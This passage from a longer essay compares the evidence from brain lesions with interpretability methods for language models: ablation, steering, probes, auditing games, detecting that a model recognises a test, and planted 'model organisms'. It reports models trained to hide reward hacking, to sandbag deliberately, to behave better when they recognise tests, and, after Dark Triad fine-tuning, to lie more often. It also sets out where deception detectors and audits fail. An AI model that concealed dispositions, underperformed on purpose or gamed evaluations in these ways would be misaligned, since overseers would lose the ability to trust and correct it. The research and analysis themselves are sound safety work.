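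In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues used this method on 17 people who had begun to commit crimes after brain damage. The lesions were scattered but all connected to the same network. The team found a similar pattern in another 23 people, for whom it was less clear that the damage came before the crimes. *The origins of evil* (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) also studied 17 people who became antisocial after brain lesions, with 655 other lesions as a control. They looked for regions that tend to be active together with the damaged areas, using 143 imaging studies of antisocial behaviour.

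*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* studied people who became aggressive after an injury. Of the 30 who had reportedly committed crimes, 25 belonged to one cluster, whose lesions were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The researchers compared the lesions in this cluster with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms.

These figures do not give the chance that damage leads to crime. Of the 47 people in the cluster, 22 had no reported crime, even though the study had selected people for their aggression. Estimating the risk would require starting with everyone who has the damage. Suppose that 2 per cent of people with brain injuries turn to crime, and that this network is damaged in 83 per cent of them and in 20 per cent of other injured people. Among 10,000 injured people, 166 of the 200 who turn to crime would have the damage, as would 1,960 of the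 9,800 others. Only about 8 per cent of people with the damage (166 of 2,126) would turn to crime.

The method also relies on connections measured in healthy people, so it does not measure how the injury changed the patient's own network. With 17 or 40 cases, a few wrongly drawn lesions or misleading case histories could affect the result. The studies give some evidence that damage to this network contributes to antisocial behaviour, but they can't show how much it contributes in any one person.

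### Ablation and redundant pathways

Ablation in a neural network is the counterpart of a brain lesion. Researchers set some of the network's activations to zero or another fixed value, or remove a direction from them as Elazar's team did, and see how the output changes. Unlike researchers who study brain injuries, they can choose the exact site, restore the network afterwards and repeat the test on thousands of inputs.

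A component can play a part in a behaviour even if ablating it changes nothing, because a second component may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either A or B is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X is 0 | Output when X is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
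| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either A or B alone makes no difference, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters, although together they produce every output of 1. Another researcher might keep only A, see that the network still works, and conclude that A is the mechanism, while a third could conclude the same about B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between them, because A and B are equally simple.

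Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A influences the output. The same test works for B. In this small network the researcher knows which interventions to try, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and the backup may involve more than two components or operate only on certain inputs. Researchers have found this kind of compensation in real language models and call it the hydra effect.

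A patient can recover an ability after a stroke as other brain regions take over some of the work, so normal behaviour after damage does not prove that the damaged region was irrelevant. Similarly, if a company ablates a "deception" direction and its model still lies, the direction may never have mattered, or another mechanism in the model may be able to produce the same lie.

An ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Setting an activation to zero may put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the output may then get worse for reasons unrelated to the component's normal function. Random ablations of the same size help show how much of the damage any such disruption would cause.

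### What steering shows

Steering usually tests whether adding something produces the behaviour, while ablation tests whether removing something stops it. When researchers add a persona vector and the model's answers become crueller, they have shown that this change to the activations can cause cruel answers, but not that the model's ordinary cruel answers come about in the same way. Similarly, an injection of adrenaline makes the heart race, but a fast pulse can have other causes, such as running.

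Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering direction as a "control handle". The direction may combine several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and strong steering may work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. For example, a vector that makes a model give false answers might do so by weakening its recall of facts. The model would then be mistaken rather than deceptive, and a test that counted only false answers would not distinguish the two.

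A better test starts from cases where the behaviour occurred without steering. Suppose a model sometimes lies to customers about a refund. A researcher could check that the suspected direction becomes active before the lie, remove it in the same conversations, and see whether the lies stop. She would also remove random directions of similar size, check that the model could still recall the refund policy, and repeat the test with new customers. If the lies stopped only when she removed the suspected direction, she would have good evidence that it contributes to them. If they continued, she would still have to check whether a second pathway was producing them.

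### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match each claim to one of three levels of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table applies the levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do activations differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
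| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the requests tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful request. What change would have made it refuse? | With this change, it would have refused on this occasion | The same change would work for other requests |

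Observation alone cannot establish that activations cause a refusal, because an earlier part of the network may influence both. For instance, an early layer might detect violent words and then affect a middle layer and, by a separate route, the decision to refuse. A probe on the middle layer would predict refusals very well, but changing that layer would not affect whether the model refuses.

Interventions usually measure an average effect over many inputs. An average can hide opposite effects, so it does not establish what would have happened in one case. If steering makes a model refuse 30 of 100 requests it would have answered and answer 10 it would have refused, refusals rise by 20, but you cannot tell from the average which requests changed.

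In Pearl's scheme, evaluating a counterfactual claim takes three steps. The researcher infers the background conditions of a particular case from what actually happened, changes the one thing in question, and works out the new result with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues think most interpretability studies cannot do this because they lack a model of which background conditions to hold fixed.

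This seems too pessimistic about narrow questions. If an engineer has saved the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose each word, she can rerun the same answer with one activation changed and see what the model would have written. A question such as "Would the model have told the truth if it had not intended to deceive?" is harder, because she must first establish which activations make up the intention and what else should stay the same without it.

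For people, experiments cannot answer even the narrow question. At Brian Dugan's sentencing, the defence's argument implied that he might have controlled himself in 1983 if his brain had been normal. Studies that compare psychopaths with other people are observational. Studies of injured veterans come closer to interventions, but they describe groups. Nobody can return Dugan to the day of the murder with a different brain, so any claim about what he would have done must rest partly on theory.

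Joshi's team also checked how researchers word their claims. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and rated 53.5 per cent as worded more strongly than the method justified. In 12 per cent of claims the wording was two levels too strong, as when a paper used a probe and reported that a model "encodes" a concept. The exact figures deserve little weight, because seven language models that rated the claims agreed only moderately about their strength, and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the concept. When the team allowed for some common phrases, the share of overstated claims fell to 47 per cent. A court or a regulator could still misread such wording, since few people outside the field know the convention.

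### Predicting without knowing the cause

A measurement can forecast behaviour without detecting its cause. Like the brain decoder that relied on button presses, a probe can respond to a correlate and still predict well until conditions change.

Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's lies are long and only 10 per cent of its honest replies are. A probe that responds only to length will detect 90 per cent of the lies and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the honest replies, which may be good enough while the model's use doesn't change. If a company then limits all the model's replies to two sentences, the probe will detect no lies, even though the model lies as often as before.

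Some researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, would judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring a full account of how the network works internally. This is reasonable when the task closely resembles the intended use and someone keeps checking the error rate. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies confidence in another only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the first task but fail on the second. They cite probes that fail on unfamiliar data and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when a user rephrases the question.

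Acting on a correlate can also stop it from predicting behaviour. If a company trains its model to score lower on the length probe, the model may just learn to tell shorter lies. Similarly, a drug that raised offenders' cingulate activity might leave their behaviour unchanged, even if low activity had predicted rearrest perfectly before treatment.

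## Can internal measurements show anything that behaviour does not?

If researchers could watch a model in every situation it will encounter, they would not need to look inside it to forecast its behaviour. In practice they see only a small sample, which may leave out the situations that matter. If a model never sabotages its user's work in 3,000 typical conversations, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 10,000 acts of sabotage in ten million conversations.

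Larger tests help only if they include whatever triggers the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. Testers who never mentioned Anthropic could ask such a model any number of questions without seeing anything odd.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it would misbehave in 2 per cent of real conversations, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate will be 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true one. Running more tests of the same kind will reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

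*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models asked outright whether they were being tested. In one study it cites, models were more deceptive when prompts looked like a benchmark than in natural conversations, and the gap was wider in larger models. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better during tests, but a gap in either direction makes the test a poor guide to ordinary use.

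*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters recognised when they were being tested. It checked whether a linear probe could detect from a model's activations that it was being tested, whether the model mentioned this in its output, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed its behaviour. The three measures did not agree. A model may therefore represent that it is being tested without writing anything about it.

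The team also compared copies of OLMo from different stages of training. The representation was already there after pretraining, grew stronger when the model learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same, but the effects of steering grew at every stage. Distinguishing exam questions from letters helps a model predict text, so the representation's early appearance is not a sign of cunning. The growth in steering effects is more worrying, since it suggests that training can make behaviour more sensitive to this direction even when the representation, as measured by a probe, gets no stronger.

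Measuring whether a model recognises a test could make behavioural tests more informative, even if the measurement provides no information about sabotage. In the example above, testers who could pick out the 10 per cent of tests the model had not recognised would find misbehaviour in 2 per cent of them, which is the true rate. This assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use in other ways. If they were also the easiest tests, the estimate would still be too low.

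### Searching for planted behaviour

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the model is scored, and the model's makers had trained it to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. Some of the methods in the study do not require looking inside the model. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it learned to hide when speaking as the assistant. The number of successful teams therefore does not show how much internal measurements helped.

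Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri's team instead used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, so the game could be repeated with different tools. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining the behaviours and methods produced 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

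With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best additional tools used no internal measurements. Each had a second language model write many varied prompts. The most successful tool gave the model being tested the beginning of a text to continue, without any conversation format, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. After the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because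 the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the investigator followed up these leads.

This comparison probably overstates how well the outside tools work. Text completion succeeded in up to 86.6 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, which is unsurprising, because those models had learned to continue documents describing their own hidden behaviour. Such documents would not usually exist for a tendency that arose by accident. The scoring was also generous, since the investigator knew there was something to find and was not penalised for nine false accusations. A company auditing a new model would not know whether there was anything to find, or which of ten suspicions was correct.

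Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator work out what to ask about. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias became apparent. However, with one of the outside tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

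### What is left after asking the model

An internal tool can seem useful only because nobody asked the model to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 small models to separate the information that internal tools provide from the information in a model's own explanations. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about the case, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. Some models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some were trained to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explanation. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows the investigator's accuracy with different kinds of help.

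| Information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Program that knows the form of the rule | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking for reasons worked best when the reasons were true. Relevance patching, which traces a decision back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed, added about 4 to 6 percentage points in every condition. The sparse autoencoder and several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching detected which facts affected the decision, while most of the other tools detected only which facts were in the question.

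The program in the last row had no internal access. It searched for decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no checks, that fitted the ten decisions, using no information about each rule except that it was such a tree. This achieved between about half and nearly all of the improvement from relevance patching. The investigator also could not choose its questions. Changing one fact at a time and checking whether the decision changed might have revealed much of what relevance patching did.

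Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal reading can add. Let *D* be the decisions observed so far, *V* the model's explanation, *X* a new case, *Y* the model's decision in that case, and *W* the internal reading. Then

best accuracy with *W* − best accuracy without *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the average amount by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the other information. It is measured in nats, a unit like the bit. If *I* is 0.02, the reading can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the reading contains only information already available from the decisions and explanation, it adds nothing, however accurate it is by itself. A brain scan has to meet the same requirement, called incremental validity, when a court already knows a prisoner's age and record.

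Internal measurements should help most when the investigator has seen little behaviour. When the investigator saw only three decisions from models without truthful explanations, relevance patching added about 10 points, roughly twice as much as with ten decisions. However, internal measurements are also hardest to check when there is little behaviour to compare them with.

### The argument for starting with behaviour

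Some philosophers think that no amount of internal evidence can establish what a model believes or intends. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that these attributions depend on how a system behaves across many contexts. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A barrister may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Her plans and statements in court would be the same either way, so probe evidence that "my client is innocent" was guiding them would not show whether she believed it or only accepted it. We would learn more by seeing whether she would hire him to look after her children.

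Friedman and Duede compare interpretability with research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects by producing an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Once they watched the fish hunt, they realised that signals across the whole body usually came from other fish, while signals from prey reached only a small part of it. When they tested such localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should use observed behaviour to work out which mechanisms to look for.

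Their alternative is to vary a model's instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history and record what it does. They cite a study by Geng and colleagues in which models answered moral or political questions and made related choices, such as whether to use disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated beliefs and their choices shifted. The researchers could establish this without deciding whether the models had beliefs.

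This is a good argument against reading a mental label directly from activations. It matters less for forecasting sabotage, since a forecast can be right whether or not the model "intends" anything. Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are insufficient and not the main source of evidence, but they do not call them worthless. They also accept that conclusions from one context may not hold in another, and that a model might change its behaviour when it detects that it is being observed.

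The last point makes their own standard of evidence harder to meet. They recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. If the hypothesis is that a model is safe, a test is not severe when an unsafe model could recognise it and pass by behaving well. To make the test severe, researchers have to find out whether the model recognised it. The model's words may not reveal that, so behaviour-first researchers also have a reason to use internal measurements.

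### What a deception detector would have to detect

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a related difficulty for anyone who starts with the network's internals. Calling a model strategically deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, while interpretability research describes how a network computes its output. Nobody has established how these two kinds of description correspond.

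Some descriptions of a model's state may correspond to a single internal measurement. Researchers have found a "refusal direction" that reliably makes a model refuse a request, so they can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction. Deception may have no such counterpart. It could consist of several simpler states, or a network could produce it in different ways depending on how a question is worded. It could also be like a chess program's knowledge that one move is better than another, which comes from searching through many possible continuations and is not stored in any one place. The essay cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building.

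Deception may work in any of these ways, but the essay offers no evidence that it does. Probes have succeeded in detecting instructed lies, but this does not settle the question, because following an instruction to lie may have a simple internal counterpart even if strategic deception has none.

The essay suggests studying the capacities that strategic deception probably requires. These include representing the world, oneself and what users believe, pursuing long-term goals, and reasoning in ways that an overseer can't see. They occur often enough for researchers to collect examples without waiting for a case of strategic deception. But most of them are harmless by themselves. For example, a good teacher has to represent a pupil's mistaken beliefs in order to correct them. A model that lacked one of these capacities probably couldn't deceive strategically, but finding all of them in a model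 would not show that it is disposed to deceive.

### Checking a reading where behaviour is uninformative

Researchers estimate a detector's error rates by testing it on known cases, which they usually identify from behaviour. But they want to use the detector on models whose behaviour reveals nothing. Doctors face a milder version of this problem. They can check a blood test against biopsies and then use it on patients who have not had a biopsy, as long as the two groups are similar. A model that conceals a disposition differs from the known cases because its behaviour does not reveal the disposition, so the estimated error rates may not apply to it.

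Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model would sabotage work if it could get away with it. A probe catches 96 per cent of models that researchers trained to sabotage, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The new model passes. The probability that it would sabotage work falls to about 0.5 per cent if the probe is just as good at catching models whose sabotage arose by accident, but only to about 7.6 per cent if it catches 30 per cent of them. The company cannot determine from the results on trained models which figure to use.

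In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately, and another tried to identify those models. Internal probes showed promise, but the second team had trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating them, which undermined its trust in the results. At first, the team classified only one of five models correctly.

Models with planted dispositions, often called model organisms, are the best available response to this problem, because their makers know which disposition they planted even when the model hides it. But planting can damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 of Zhong's models had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Retraining them to follow the same rules by a gentler method largely repaired this.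 One internal tool, the logit lens, translates activations from partway through the network into the words they would predict. It tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore be due to damage to the models.

Planting a disposition can also make internal tools look more effective than they are. In another set of models, Wang and colleagues found that training on invented documents left traces in the activations even when the model read unrelated text, and that these traces gave clues to the planted behaviour. A tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. Researchers can partly address this by planting the same disposition with several methods and testing a detector on models made with a method they did not use when building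 the detector. A detector that passes is more likely to work on an accidental disposition, though no number of planted models can guarantee this.

Researchers can also use internal measurements to obtain new behavioural evidence. If steering stopped a model from representing a conversation as a test, they could observe how it behaved. But the false confessions under honesty steering show that steering can produce behaviour that the unaltered model would never show. It is safer to treat the reading as a lead, as the investigator did with AI regulation, and then look for the behaviour in the unaltered model. Researchers may lose some time if the reading is misleading, but if it is correct, they can find evidence that anyone can check. If the internal tools find nothing, however, there is no lead to follow, and the company has to rely on the tools without knowing their error rate.

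### Weights, conversations and personas

A forecast may be about a model's weights, a single conversation or a persona, and some internal measurements change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that indicates how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant persona, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an "evil" persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues reported something similar for a direction that indicates whether a claim is true. A researcher who measured either direction only in the default assistant could easily mistake the assistant persona's preferences or beliefs for those of the model as a whole.

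We can separate the two by writing the chance of harm in a given situation as a sum over personas:

P(harm) = Σ P(persona) × P(harm | persona)

Suppose the assistant persona is active in 99.9 per cent of conversations and does harm in one in 100,000 of them, while a hostile persona is active in the other 0.1 per cent and does harm in one in five. Harm would then occur in about 21 of every 100,000 conversations, with the hostile persona responsible for 20 of them. Internal measurements from ordinary conversations would be accurate for the assistant persona but would miss nearly all of the risk.

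On this account, the weights are disposed to adopt certain personas in certain circumstances, and each persona has its own dispositions. Measuring which persona is active may be easier than measuring everything it might do. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. In one model, four dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation between characters, while in another it took 19. In all three, the dimension that captured the most variation was how close the character was to the default assistant. A company could use such a measurement to detect that a model has drifted away from the assistant, even without knowing what the new character would do.

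Some dispositions are specific to a single conversation. Geng and colleagues found that a model's choices changed after it had read or argued about a subject, even though its weights stayed the same. An internal measurement taken at the start of a long conversation may therefore be out of date by the end. It may also stop applying if the service switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the new model receives the text but has to build its own internal states from it. For example, if the first model had been planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the second might well choose "habit".

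### Human trait labels in a language model

Researchers often name a model's persona after a human trait, but the name may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, studied the traits psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. They fine-tuned seven language models on the highest-scoring answers to questionnaires for each trait, using as few as 36 items. They then gave the models a different questionnaire that measures all three traits on a scale from 1 to 5.

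| Trait in the training data | Machiavellianism score | Narcissism score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Training on any of the traits raised all three scores. Every group of trained models scored highest on Machiavellianism, but psychopathy scores rose the most in every group. Models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher for psychopathy than models trained on psychopathy did, perhaps partly because OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the 64 psychopathy items from its models' training data.

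Lulla and colleagues see a parallel with people, in whom the three traits overlap and Machiavellianism and psychopathy are the most closely related, so some spillover is expected. But a label should also distinguish one trait from another, and the training seems mostly to have produced a general antisocial character. A trait vector extracted from the psychopathy-trained models may therefore not measure psychopathy in particular.

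Training also changed the models' choices. In three situations where lying was advantageous, models without the training lied 1.03 times on average, compared with 1.62 after training on narcissism, 1.53 after psychopathy and 1.43 after Machiavellianism. Lulla and colleagues note that lying was also associated with narcissism in their study of people. However, the statistical model behind that finding predicted new participants' narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average would have, so the finding is weak evidence that models and people share a trait.

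Similar answers can also have different causes. A person who reports enjoying other people's pain is describing a feeling, whether or not the report is honest, while the fine-tuned models had learned to agree or disagree with such statements. The team made no internal measurements that might have shown what caused the models' answers. The models had also become worse at following instructions, because they had adapted to the short answers in the training data. The usual measure of psychopathy in prisoners, the PCL-R, relies partly on a record of past conduct, which a newly trained model does not have.

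Describing the behaviour itself avoids most of these problems. In moral dilemmas where the harmful act was wrong by both rules and consequences, the psychopathy-trained models endorsed it 50 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the original models. Another team can check that claim, and look for internal measurements that predict the behaviour, without deciding whether a language model can be a psychopath.
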